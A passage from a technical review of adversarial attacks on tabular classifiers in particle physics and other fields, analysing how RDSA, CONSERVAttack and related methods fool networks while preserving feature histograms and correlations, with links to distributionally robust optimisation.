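| Numbers needed to specify the joint histogram | 99 | 999 | about $10^{30}$ |
| Fixed by the marginals | 18 | 27 | 270 |
| Fixed by the correlations | 1 | 3 | 435 |
| Left free | 80 | 969 | about $10^{30}$ |
| Left free if all two-dimensional histograms are fixed | 0 | 729 | about $10^{30}$ |

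Adding the correlation limit barely changes the count. With three features, it leaves 969 numbers free, compared with 972 for RDSA, the attack by Flek and colleagues that preserves only the marginals. Even checking all 435 two-dimensional histograms of a dataset with 30 features would fix only 35,505 numbers.

The count overstates an attack's freedom because fractions can't be negative, which limits how far each free number can move, and because 50,000 events occupy at most 50,000 cells. The count also doesn't show whether the classifier's answers depend on the free numbers. For example, a classifier that uses a single feature gives the same share of each answer as long as that feature's distribution stays the same.

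But one free number can be enough to change every classifier answer. With two bins per feature, the formula gives zero free numbers for two features and one for three.

### A perfect classifier that fails completely

In the coin-flip example from the previous section, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent random signs and the third feature is their product, $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. We call this class A and define class B the same way, except that $x_3 = -x_1 x_2$. Each class then has four equally likely rows.

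| Class A | Class B |
|---|---|
| $+\;+\;+$ | $+\;+\;-$ |
| $+\;-\;-$ | $+\;-\;+$ |
| $-\;+\;-$ | $-\;+\;+$ |
| $-\;-\;+$ | $-\;-\;-$ |

In both classes, every feature is positive half the time and every pair of features is independent, so all Pearson and distance correlations are 0. A perfect classifier multiplies the three signs and predicts class A if the product is positive.

Flipping the third sign in every row turns each row into its neighbour in the table, and the classifier changes every answer. The fooling ratio is 1, while $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and $\Delta_F$ are both 0, in the pooled data and within each class. (In a finite sample, the zeros are exact only if the rows within each class occur equally often.) Fixing all distance correlations, or even all two-dimensional histograms, wouldn't prevent the attack. The pairwise statistics leave one number free, the share of rows with three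 plus signs. It is 1/4 in class A and 0 in class B, the highest and lowest values those statistics allow.

Real classes usually differ in their marginals and correlations too, and a classifier that relies on those differences is harder to fool. For a linear classifier there is even a hard ceiling. Suppose it answers A whenever a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, is positive. The mean of this score within class A depends only on the means of the features, and its variance depends only on their standard deviations and correlations. If an attack preserves all of these within the class, the score keeps its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For $\mu > 0$, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality then gives

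$$\text{share of class A with a score of 0 or less} \;\leq\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}$$

If the mean score is two standard deviations above zero, at most 20% of class A can be misclassified, compared with 2.3% for a normally distributed score. FGSM fools linear classifiers by shifting the mean score, which fixed marginals rule out. Small tolerances allow only a small shift. For example, moving 30 uncorrelated, equally weighted features by 0.03 standard deviations each in the harmful direction shifts the score by only 0.16 of its standard deviation.

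### Exchanging whole rows

Another way to get a high fooling ratio doesn't change the data at all. Suppose a classifier assigns a share $p$ of the inputs to class A and the rest to class B. Pair inputs from the two groups until the smaller group runs out, and let the members of each pair exchange all their features. The table contains the same rows as before in a different order, so the joint distribution of the pooled data is untouched. But both inputs in each pair now get a different answer, so under the definition that Bechtle and colleagues use,

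$$\mathcal{F} = 2\min(p,\, 1-p)$$

This is 1 if the classifier splits the data evenly and 0.6 if it assigns 70% to one class. The procedure works against any classifier that assigns inputs to both classes, including a perfect one. Nothing of interest to a physicist has changed, because every region of the data contains as many events as before.

An attack that leaves the joint distribution unchanged can't exceed this value, because the share of A answers must stay at $p$, so as many answers must change from A to B as from B to A. A higher fooling ratio therefore changes the distribution of the classifier's answers. If a classifier initially assigns 30% of the inputs to A and an attack changes 89% of its answers, the share of A must rise to at least 59%.

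The obvious remedy is to hold the statistics fixed within each true class. If signal events have an average mass of 125 and background events have an average of 90, swapping rows between the classes changes both averages, and the change is visible in each class's histogram. Without this condition, shifts in the two classes may partly cancel in the pooled histogram, because gradient-based attacks push signal events towards the background and background events towards the signal. Bechtle and colleagues describe their limits as applying to a dataset, such as an entire test set, and not to each class separately. In their two-feature toy example, however, they alter only background events.

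Physicists can't run this check on measured data because the data have no labels. A control region allows an approximate check for the background, but they have no equivalent for the signal.

Even when the constraints apply within each class, an attack can swap inputs that share a true class but that the classifier labels differently. If the classifier gets 20% of class A wrong, swapping each of these inputs with a correctly classified one changes 40% of the answers in that class. The fooling ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, if only the initially correct inputs count, as in the RDSA paper. Accuracy stays at 80% because it depends only on the joint distribution within each class, which the swaps don't change. A drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence of a real effect than a count of changed answers.

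The example with three signs also satisfies within-class limits, and it reduces accuracy from 100% to 0%. Ruling it out requires a per-input limit as well as a dataset-level one. Flipping $x_3$ moves it by two standard deviations, which most per-input limits would forbid. Exchanging rows requires similarly large moves unless the two rows are close together. The uncertainty-constrained attack adds a per-input limit based on how precisely the detector measures each feature.

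### Whether an altered input still belongs to its class

Signal and background processes can produce the same row of numbers, so the row alone doesn't determine which class an altered event belongs to. The label in a simulated dataset records only which process the simulation used, so in this sense an altered signal event remains a signal event however much its values change.

An ideal classifier takes only the row as input and picks the more likely class, based on exactly how often each class produces that row. If an attack moves a signal event to a region where background is more common, the ideal classifier changes its answer too, so we learn little about the attacked network's weaknesses by counting this change as an error. In the example with three signs, the altered class A rows are ordinary class B rows, so B is the right answer for them.

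No alternative classifier would solve that problem. Any rule that gets a share $e$ of the original rows wrong gets $1 - e$ of the flipped rows wrong, so its error on one of the two sets is at least 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Razaviyayn, Farnia and Tse (2015), in *Discrete Rényi Classifiers*, study the general problem of finding the rule with the lowest worst-case error over all distributions with given two-dimensional histograms, for pairs of features and for each feature with the class label. They conjecture that finding this rule is computationally intractable in general, but construct a randomised rule whose worst-case error is at most twice the minimum. Such a classifier gives up the information in higher-order dependencies in exchange for protection against changes in them.

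An attack can also expose a flaw that an ideal classifier doesn't share. Suppose $x_1$ is always 1 in class A and −1 in class B, and all other features are irrelevant noise. The ideal classifier uses only $x_1$. A trained network also puts small weights on the noise features, so its score is $x_1$ plus a noise term with standard deviation 0.5. An attack that rearranges the noise while preserving its means, standard deviations and correlations within each class could raise the network's error from 2.3% to at most 20%, by the inequality above. The ideal classifier would still make no errors, so the increase comes entirely from the network's weights on the noise features.

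Bechtle and colleagues aim for altered inputs that standard validation procedures would assign to class A while the classifier assigns them to another class. But these procedures compare distributions over many inputs and don't assign a class to any single one. At best, they can confirm that a set of altered inputs still looks like class A, and only if the attack preserved the statistics within that class. Determining whether the classifier is wrong about an altered input, or the input now fits the other class better, requires the input's true probability under both classes. This is known for toy data but not for a real dataset with 30 features. A tight limit on the change to each input helps, because a small change rarely moves an input from a region where one class clearly dominates to one where the other does.

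### Small moves and small shifts in distribution

The Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't reflect how far values move. Under the Wasserstein distance, by contrast, small moves always count as small. For one feature with distributions $P$ before the attack and $Q$ after it, the Wasserstein-1 distance is

$$W_1(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|z - z'|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the values $z$ of $P$ with the values $z'$ of $Q$. It is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of equal size, the best pairing matches the smallest value with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.

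Pairing each original value with its altered version is one of the possible pairings, though not necessarily the best. Hence, for feature $j$,

$$W_1(P_j, Q_j) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x'_{ij} - x_{ij}|$$

A per-input limit of $\varepsilon$ therefore keeps the Wasserstein-1 shift of every marginal below $\varepsilon$. The reverse doesn't hold, because exchanging energies between events can change the values by a large amount on average while leaving the marginal exactly the same.

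No such bound exists for $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$. In the earlier example of a spike at zero, moving 40% of a feature's values from 0 to 0.001 could give a $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ of 0.53, although the Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.0004. Moving them to an empty bin at 1,000 would give the same $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$. Moving one event in 10,000 from a well-filled bin to an empty one produces a $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ of about 0.006, whether the empty bin is adjacent or at the far end of the histogram. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that the Kullback-Leibler divergence also doesn't depend on how one measures the distance between inputs, whereas the Wasserstein distance does.

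A competition at the machine-learning conference ECML-PKDD in 2025 shows how little an attack may need to move the inputs. Participants received a neural network that distinguishes jets from top quarks from jets from W bosons, along with 5,000 test inputs of 87 features each. They had to maximise

$$S = \mathrm{FR} \cdot e^{-20D}$$

where FR is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. $D$ is the average L1 change of the successfully altered inputs, and the L1 change of an input is the sum of the absolute changes in its features.

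Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025) describe the winning attack in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution*. While the classifier keeps its original prediction for an input, gradient descent pushes the input towards the other class. Once the prediction flips, gradient descent instead reduces the L1 size of the change. They ran 150 rounds of this with 20 parallel runs each and kept the smallest successful change for every input. Some runs started from a random mixture of the input and an example of the opposite class, which helped with the hardest inputs, where following the local gradient works poorly.

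The network had classified all 5,000 inputs correctly, and the attack flipped every classification with an average L1 change of about 0.0012. It scored 0.9756, about 0.04 ahead of second place. A simpler version with a single long gradient descent scored 0.934.

Stefanopoulos and Voskou did not report the effect on feature distributions or correlations, but the inequality partly bounds it. The Wasserstein-1 shifts of all 87 marginals add up to at most 0.0012, and no feature's mean can move by more than that. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 5,000 values has a standard error of 0.014, so sampling noise would hide the shift. The histograms could still change noticeably if some features have spikes, such as zeros in unused places, and the competition's score doesn't penalise such changes.

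### Distributionally robust optimisation

The idea of a worst case over a set of distributions is much older than these attacks. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, chooses a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{Q}$, called the ambiguity set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

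The inner maximisation is an attack, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is its admissible set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024) trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

Scarf's ambiguity set contains all distributions with given moments. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same moments, so such sets always include implausible ones. This led researchers to use balls, which contain all distributions within some distance of the observed data and shrink to the data as the radius goes to zero. Fixed marginals and correlations, like fixed moments, don't narrow the set to the data. Even with both tolerances at zero, the flipped signs and the exchanged rows remain admissible.

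The choice of distance determines what an attack within the ball can do. An f-divergence, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes. A distribution at a finite Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed data can't contain any new rows, so an attack can only give existing rows more or less weight. A Wasserstein ball lets an attack change the values in the rows.

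Per-input limits are a special case of limits on the distribution. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest distance any point moves, rather than the average, under the best pairing of their points. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, note that the worst case over a ball in this distance is the same as the ordinary per-input worst case. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves a related result that allows randomised attacks. Against a fixed classifier, moving the distribution within such a ball has the same power as moving each point by at most $\varepsilon$.

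A Wasserstein-2 constraint limits the root-mean-square distance moved across all inputs. Suppose four inputs must move distances of 1, 1, 1 and 3 to change the classifier's answer. A limit of 2 on each input would allow the first three moves, while a Wasserstein-2 limit of 2 allows all four because their root-mean-square is 1.73.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues measured this advantage on networks trained to resist per-input attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Average accuracy was 57.7% under a limit of 8/255 per pixel on each image, and 45.5% when the images shared a budget of the same size. The attack makes larger steps on images with larger gradients, and its loss excludes images that the network already gets wrong, so it uses none of the budget on them. With a standard loss that lacks this property, accuracy was 79%, which greatly overstates the networks' robustness.

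Their distance also treats points with different labels as infinitely far apart. Exchanging rows between classes therefore adds to the distance, because the features have to move within each class. Limits on pooled statistics don't restrict such exchanges.

### Versions that preserve the marginals

Bechtle and colleagues contrast their attack with DRO and say that most DRO formulations do not preserve marginal distributions or pairwise linear correlations. This is true of the divergence and Wasserstein balls common in machine learning. A Wasserstein ball does limit how far each marginal can shift, since no feature can move further than the whole input, but a shift within that limit can still be statistically obvious. For example, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations in every value of a feature is easy to detect in a sample of 50,000 events.

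Outside machine learning, however, researchers have long studied fixed marginals. The set of all joint distributions with given marginals is called a Fréchet class, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived bounds for such sets in 1935. Bechtle and colleagues cite a review of DRO by Rahimian and Mehrotra, whose earlier review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), has a subsection on Fréchet classes.

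Much of this work comes from finance, where the distribution of each risk (its marginal) is often better known than the dependence between risks. Suppose two investments each have a 10% chance of losing everything. Someone who puts half their money in each has a 1% chance of losing it all if the risks are independent, but a 10% chance if both always fail together, even though the marginals are the same. *Portfolio Diversification and Concentration under Dependence Uncertainty* (2026) shows that, for many common measures of risk, the best strategy against the worst dependence is to put everything into a single asset. Eckstein, Kupper and Pohl (2018), in *Robust risk aggregation with neural networks*, call the bounds from marginals alone "impractically far apart".

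Researchers have narrowed the set in ways that resemble the attacks described here. *Worst-Case Expected Shortfall with Univariate and Bivariate Marginals* (2017) fixes the marginals and keeps the joint distribution of each pair of variables close to a reference, which is stricter than preserving correlations. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) lets each marginal vary within a Wasserstein ball, much as CONSERVAttack lets each histogram vary within a tolerance. *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017), by Bartl, Kupper and colleagues, combines uncertain marginals with partial information about the joint distribution. The statement about most formulations is therefore fair, but preserving marginals under a worst-case attack is not a new idea. The target in this literature, however, is usually the total loss of a portfolio rather than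 a neural network's output.

Eckstein and colleagues come closest to combining the limits needed in the row-exchange example. They search for the worst case among distributions that have exactly the original marginals and lie within a given transport distance of the original joint distribution. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case, but they solve an equivalent minimisation, the dual problem, which approaches it from above. Applied to a classifier's error, this could in principle show how much higher the error could go than the best known attack pushes it. However, their numerical method replaces some of the constraints with penalties, so its result would be an estimate rather than a guaranteed upper bound.

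## Resampling features from their own distributions: the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack

The Random Distribution Shuffle Attack (RDSA) replaces some of an input's feature values with random draws from the histograms of those features, then checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. It sets no limit on how far a value may move. It deliberately breaks correlations because Flek and colleagues wanted training examples that would force a network to take correlations into account, since physical laws often constrain them more tightly than they constrain the distributions.

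### The algorithm

1. Divide the range of each feature into fine bins and count the inputs in each bin, over the whole dataset. The published pseudo-code uses 1,000 bins.
2. For one input, pick $n_{\text{Vars}}$ features at random.
3. Replace the value of each picked feature with a random draw from its histogram. A bin that contains 3% of the inputs has a 3% chance of supplying the new value.
4. Ask the classifier for its prediction. If the prediction has changed, keep the altered input and go on to the next one.
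5. Otherwise, redraw the same features and ask again, up to 100 times in the published experiments. If no draw works, return nothing for this input.

The attack needs the data and the classifier's answers but no gradients, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. Stefanopoulos and Voskou acknowledge that "model-agnostic shuffle-based attacks" have this advantage over their own gradient attack, which may not transfer to other models. Other attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, also rely only on the classifier's answers. According to *TabAttackBench* (2025), the Boundary Attack starts with a large change and shrinks it as long as the answer stays wrong. RDSA instead stops at the first success, however large the change.

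RDSA draws each value independently, so the histograms match the originals only on average, even before the attack takes the classifier's output into account. The name "Shuffle" is therefore slightly misleading, since a true shuffle would rearrange the existing values and leave every histogram unchanged.

### Why the histograms survive and the correlations do not

In dataset A from the toy example in the first section, energy rises in step with momentum. Suppose we repeat each of its four rows 1,000 times, then redraw every event's energy once and keep every draw, regardless of the classifier's output. Each of the four energies comes up about 1,000 times, give or take 27, so the energy histogram barely changes. But an event with a momentum of 20 is now as likely to get an energy of 90 as one of 30. All 16 combinations of momentum and energy occur about 250 times each, and the correlation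 drops from 1 to roughly 0.

With more features, the attack picks a different set for each input. Two features keep their relationship only in the inputs where the attack picked neither of them. If it redraws $m$ of $d$ features per input, a correlation $r$ therefore shrinks to about

$$r' \approx r\,\frac{(d-m)(d-m-1)}{d(d-1)}$$

For a jet classifier with 87 features, this gives the following.

| Features redrawn per input | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 87 |
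|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each correlation that remains | 78% | 59% | 29% | 9% | 0.6% | 0% |

These calculations still assume that the attack keeps every draw. They agree with the results of Flek and colleagues, who observed that the correlation matrix changed more as they redrew more features and that the correlations vanished when they redrew all of them.

### Only successful draws are kept

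RDSA keeps a draw only if it fools the classifier, so the kept draws are not a fair sample of the histogram. Suppose the classifier in the toy example labels an event as signal when momentum is below 50 and energy is above 80. It labels every event in dataset A as background. If the attack redraws only the energy, an event with a momentum of 20 or 40 is labeled signal only when the draw is 90. A draw of 90 is practically certain within 100 tries, so all 2,000 of these events end up with an energy of 90. Redrawing the energy can't change the label of the other 2,000 events. If they stay in the dataset unaltered, the mean energy rises from 60 to 85 and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0.49, more than half its maximum.

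In general, if $p(z)$ is the share of a feature's values in bin $z$, the share among the accepted draws for a given input is

$$q(z) = p(z)\,\frac{P(\text{fooled}\mid z)}{P(\text{fooled})}$$

A bin whose values fool the classifier 22% of the time, when the average is 20%, ends up 10% too full. The histogram therefore stays nearly unchanged only if no single feature has much influence on whether a draw succeeds. This is plausible for a network that spreads its decision over 87 features, but much less plausible for one that depends heavily on two or three.

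Some of the drift can also cancel between classes. Inputs first classified as A need draws that the classifier would label B, and vice versa. The resulting surpluses of A-like and B-like values offset each other in the pooled histogram only if the classes are balanced. Suppose a classifier predicts rain for 20% of days, both in the original data and when all features are redrawn. Humidity is high on 80% of the redrawn days classified as rainy and 17.5% of those classified as dry, which makes 30% overall. A fully successful attack flips every prediction, so 80% of days are now classified as rainy and the share of humid days rises to 67.5%.

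Redrawing features without querying the classifier removes the selection effect. In *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution*, Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025) generated training data this way to defend against RDSA. They redrew 5 or 10 of the 87 features and kept every draw, so the new values were fair samples from the histograms, though many of the draws would not have fooled the classifier.

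### Why a high fooling ratio is easy to reach

If an attack redraws every feature, the new row is unrelated to the original. If the classifier assigns 5% of such random rows to class B, an input from class A has a 5% chance of changing class on one draw and a 99.4% chance of doing so at least once in 100 draws. Even at 1% per draw, the chance over 100 draws is 63%. The fooling ratio at this setting therefore depends mostly on the number of tries, and it would be no lower for a perfect classifier.

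The new answer may also be right. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, redrawing hundreds of pixels independently gives each one a plausible brightness but turns the image into unrecognisable noise. A network that then changes its answer from 3 to 8 has not made a meaningful mistake. Results are more informative when few features are redrawn, because most of the original input remains.

RDSA can fool a classifier without changing the correlations between features, so the nearly unchanged histograms don't support Flek and colleagues' conclusion that altered correlations must fool the networks. For example, a classifier might use a single feature and label an input "signal" when that feature is positive, as it is for half of the inputs. RDSA redraws the feature for each input until its sign changes, which takes two tries on average. The fooling ratio is 100%, and the pooled histogram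 stays the same apart from sampling noise, even if the feature was never correlated with any other. The attack has broken the link between the feature and the class, which doesn't appear in a correlation matrix of the features. Drawing the new values only from inputs of the same class would prevent this. If the signal class contains only positive values, no draw could change how a signal event is classified.

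### Results on six tasks

The RDSA paper covers two tasks from particle physics and four from other fields. The Higgs task uses a small network to detect Higgs bosons that decay into invisible particles. The jet task is to tell top-quark jets from W-boson jets, as in the competition described in the previous section. Outside physics, the networks predict whether it will rain in Australia the next day, recognise MNIST digits, identify a person's activity from smartphone motion sensors, and predict whether a patient in intensive care will die.

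| Task | Features | Features open to redrawing | Classes | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible Higgs decay | 8 | 8 | 2 | 210 |
| Jet type | 87 | 87 | 2 | 59,263 |
| Rain in Australia | 21 | 9 | 2 | 1,421 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 560 | 10 | 111,514 |
| Human activity | 561 | 548 | 6 | 82,902 |
| Intensive-care mortality | 153 | 33 | 2 | 65,093 |

Flek and colleagues left out features that are categorical or have very few distinct values. For each task they varied $n_{\text{Vars}}$, from 1 up to the number in the third column (from 10 in the jet task), and recorded four measures. Three of them have come up already: the fooling ratio among initially correct inputs, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, and the average absolute change per entry of the correlation matrix. The fourth is the mean change per feature,

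$$\langle c_f\rangle = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}|C_{ij}-A_{ij}|$$

where $C$ holds the clean values, $A$ the altered ones, $N$ is the number of inputs and $F$ the number of features. Where applicable, they first expressed each feature in standard deviations from its mean. On that scale, redrawing a normally distributed feature moves it by 1.13 on average, which is enormous by the standards of a per-input attack.

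They plot the fooling ratios, with error bars from ten runs, and describe the ratios as high. On all six tasks, both the fooling ratio and the mean change rose with the number of redrawn features.

For the two physics networks, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ was on the order of 0.01. Sampling noise could account for much of that. If the attack redrew a feature in all of 50,000 inputs and kept every draw, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.016 with 100 bins or 0.022 with 200. This is lower than the distance between two independent samples would be, because the new values come from the dataset's own histogram. For the weather network, the distance grew from 0.01 to 0.1 as the attack redrew more features. The imbalance between rainy and dry days could have contributed to this growth through the selection effect.

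Saala first split the data in half so that even an unaltered sample would differ somewhat from its reference, then tested RDSA with the same $\chi^2$ test that PGD failed. Saala concluded that RDSA would go "unnoticed" when features are compared one at a time.

Changes in the correlation matrix are harder to compare across tasks. In the mortality task, 120 of the 153 features never change, so 61% of feature pairs keep their correlation. These pairs lower the average change per entry, even if the attack removes every correlation among the other 33 features.

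### The falling distance in the mortality task

In the mortality task, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ fell and the fooling ratio rose as the attack redrew more features. The best combination of the two came from redrawing about half of the 33 continuous features, with $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ on the order of 0.01. Flek and colleagues suggest that the attack needs less extreme values in each feature when it can change more of them.

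A simple model supports the idea. Suppose the classifier adds up standard normal features with equal weights, and a patient's prediction changes when the redrawn features sum to more than 2. If the attack redraws one feature, the accepted values all exceed 2 and average 2.4, but if it redraws 16 features, the accepted values average only 0.29 per feature.

But redrawing more features also replaces more values in every column. With one feature per patient, the attack changes at most 3% of each column, compared with 48% for 16 features. In this model the two effects nearly cancel, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is about 0.05 in both cases. Less extreme values can therefore explain a falling distance only if their effect is larger than that of the extra replacements. On the weather data, where the distance rose, the extra replacements presumably had the larger effect.

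Another possible cause is that the pseudo-code returns only the inputs on which the attack succeeds. If Flek and colleagues compared only those inputs with the full test set, then with few redrawn features they were comparing patients whose predictions change easily with all patients. The histograms of these two groups differ even before the attack changes anything. As the fooling ratio rises, the returned group becomes more like the full test set, which alone would reduce the distance.

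### Comparison with LowProFool

Flek and colleagues used LowProFool as their reference attack. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, developed it with loan applications in mind. A bank employee will look closely at an applicant's income but hardly at the number of pets, so a dishonest applicant should lie about the pets. The attack looks for a change $r$ that minimises

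$$g(r) = L(x+r,\,t) + \lambda\,\|v \odot r\|_p$$

where $t$ is the class that the attacker wants and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The vector $v$ contains the importance of each feature, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, so changes to important features cost more. Ballet and colleagues took the absolute correlation between a feature and the class as its importance. The attack follows the gradient for a fixed number of steps, clips each feature to its observed range, and keeps the successful version with the lowest weighted change. On four credit datasets it succeeded for 86% of inputs in one case and for about 95% in the others.

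This objective does not constrain feature histograms. Like FGSM, the attack may shift a feature in the same direction in many inputs, and clipping can then concentrate its values at one end of the range.

LowProFool's $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ was typically two to ten times as large as RDSA's. For one momentum feature in the jet task, Flek and colleagues show that LowProFool changed the histogram drastically while RDSA barely changed it, at comparable fooling ratios.

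This is an easy standard to meet, though. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared five attacks on five datasets. Among the three that set no fixed limit on the size of a change, LowProFool produced the most noticeable changes. It also altered features with narrow distributions about as strongly as FGSM and PGD did, and a given shift is easiest to see in a narrow histogram. The result shows that RDSA preserves histograms better than an attack that ignores them, but it doesn't show that RDSA is close to the best possible trade-off.

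### Limits

Flek and colleagues warn that RDSA becomes volatile without a lot of data. The activity dataset has 8,239 training inputs, so a histogram with 1,000 bins would average about eight inputs per bin, and the attack would reproduce the random gaps and peaks of that sample. RDSA also needs enough continuous features. It can technically redraw categorical features too, but Flek and colleagues say this can heavily bias their distributions.

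Independent draws also create rows that can't exist. The Higgs network receives the angle between two jets and the angle between each jet and the missing momentum, all measured in the same plane. Given any two of these angles, the third has at most two possible values, and a random draw will almost never produce one of them. The mortality data have a similar problem because a separate yes-or-no feature records whether staff measured a given vital sign. The attack doesn't change that feature, so it could assign a new temperature to a patient whose temperature nobody took.

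A physicist could spot the attack at once from a correlation matrix, without looking for impossible angles. Redrawing only 10 of 87 features reduces a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.63. With 50,000 events per sample, that drop is more than 25 times the standard error of 0.0063 calculated earlier for nearly independent features.

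## Searching for misclassification under limits on both statistics: CONSERVAttack

CONSERVAttack, by Bechtle and colleagues, differs from RDSA in that it tries to preserve the correlation matrix as well as the histograms. It adjusts one feature of one event at a time. The classifier's gradient determines whether the feature's value goes up or down, and the dataset's statistics determine how far.

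### A list of candidates for each value

For every event, the attack computes the gradient of the loss and keeps only the sign $s_{ij}$ for each feature, as FGSM does. But instead of moving every feature by the same amount, CONSERVAttack draws up a list of possible new values,

$$x_{ij} + s_{ij}\,(p_{\min} + m\,\varepsilon_{\text{step}}), \qquad m = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest change allowed and $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$ is the spacing between candidates. In the main experiment on the Higgs dataset both are 0.0005, so the candidates lie 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015 and so on from the current value. Alternatively, the user sets the number of candidates. The attack then spreads them between the current value and the feature's highest or lowest value in the dataset, depending on the sign.

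Some candidates can therefore be far from the current value. The gradient only describes how the loss changes near that value, so a long move in the same direction may overshoot the region where the classifier goes wrong. The attack doesn't compute the loss at each candidate. It only checks afterwards whether the classifier now misclassifies the event.

### Picking the candidate that disturbs the dataset least

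For each candidate, the attack works out what $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and $\Delta_F$ would be if it made that change. It then picks the candidate with the lowest cost

$$\mathcal{C} = \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{JS}} + \beta\,\Delta_F$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weight of the two statistics. Both terms compare the altered dataset with the original one, so a change that undoes some earlier distortion lowers the cost.

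Suppose a feature's 50,000 original values fill 200 bins evenly, with 250 in each. Earlier changes have raised its $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ to 0.01, and the attack now reaches an event in a bin that contains 255 values. The table compares three candidates using the weights from the Higgs experiment, $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$. The changes in $\Delta_F$ are made up but plausible in size. All changes are in millionths.

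| Candidate | Values now in that bin | $4 \times$ change in $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ | Change in $\Delta_F$ | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same bin | 255 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| One bin away | 260 | +24 | +0.2 | +24.2 |
| Two bins away | 245 | −36 | +0.4 | −35.6 |

The attack picks the longest move because that move takes a value out of an overfull bin and puts it into a depleted one. At the start, when the dataset still matches the original, every move adds to the penalty, and the shortest usually adds the least. Once the histograms have drifted a little, the move with the lowest penalty may be of any length in the direction of the gradient. The minimum change of 0.0005 is therefore a poor guide to how far events end up from where they started.

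### Where the fooling comes from

The cost contains no term for the classifier, so minimising it alone would leave the data unchanged, at a cost of 0. To prevent this, the attack only considers candidates that lie at least $p_{\min}$ from the current value, on the side where the loss initially rises. It therefore has to move each feature in that direction, and the cost only determines how far. Over ten iterations, these moves add up across 30 or 87 features, for the same reason that FGSM's small steps do.

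The paper describes an option called `nc`, for "no change", in two ways. According to the main text, it lets the attack skip a value when no candidate stays within certain caps. According to the table of settings in the appendix, it allows "no change" as a candidate. The second description can't be literally correct. On the original dataset, "no change" would have the lowest cost for the first value and, because the data would stay the same, for every later value too. Both main experiments had the option switched on and fooled the classifier on most events, so skipping must be a fallback.

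The uncertainty-constrained attack by Flek and colleagues includes the classifier's loss in its objective, so it can balance damage to the classifier against damage to the statistics. CONSERVAttack instead picks the candidate that disturbs the dataset least, even when only another candidate would flip the prediction.

### Caps on single changes, and a mask for fooled events

The caps just mentioned limit how much a single change may alter $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and $\Delta_F$, but not the totals. In the jet experiment, the cap on $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ was 0.003, but the final average was 0.045, 15 times as much. A user therefore can't directly set the tolerances $\tau$ and $\kappa$ from the earlier definition of the admissible set. To keep the total $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ below 0.02, for example, they would have to adjust the settings, run the attack and measure the result.

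In a large sample, the caps probably reject very little. Moving one of $n$ values to another bin changes $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{n}}$$

and this maximum requires a value that was alone in its bin to enter an empty one. With 50,000 events the maximum is 0.0037, which is below the cap of 0.006 in the Higgs experiment. That cap could reject a change only in a dataset with fewer than about 19,000 events.

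The cap on $\Delta_F$ is not much stricter. Suppose there are 30 nearly uncorrelated features, and an event's other features are each about one standard deviation from their means. If one feature moves by $\Delta$ standard deviations, its 29 correlations each change by about $\Delta/n$, and $\Delta_F$ changes by at most about $1.4\,\Delta/n$. With $n = 50{,}000$ events, the Higgs cap of 0.0002 would stop only moves of more than seven standard deviations, though it would be tighter for events with several extreme values. Unless the software alters many events together before it checks the caps, the attack preserves the statistics almost entirely by choosing the candidate that changes them least.

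A mask records which events already fool the classifier. By default, the attack leaves these events unchanged in later iterations, although they still count towards the histograms and the correlation matrix. So if 80% of the events fool the classifier after five iterations, the attack can adjust only the other 20% to repair the distortions. With another setting, the attack keeps adjusting events that already fool the classifier, reducing their effect on the statistics while keeping them misclassified. The winning attack in the ECML-PKDD competition similarly shrank its changes after each flip. Bechtle and colleagues left this setting off in all their experiments.

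### Updating the statistics after one change

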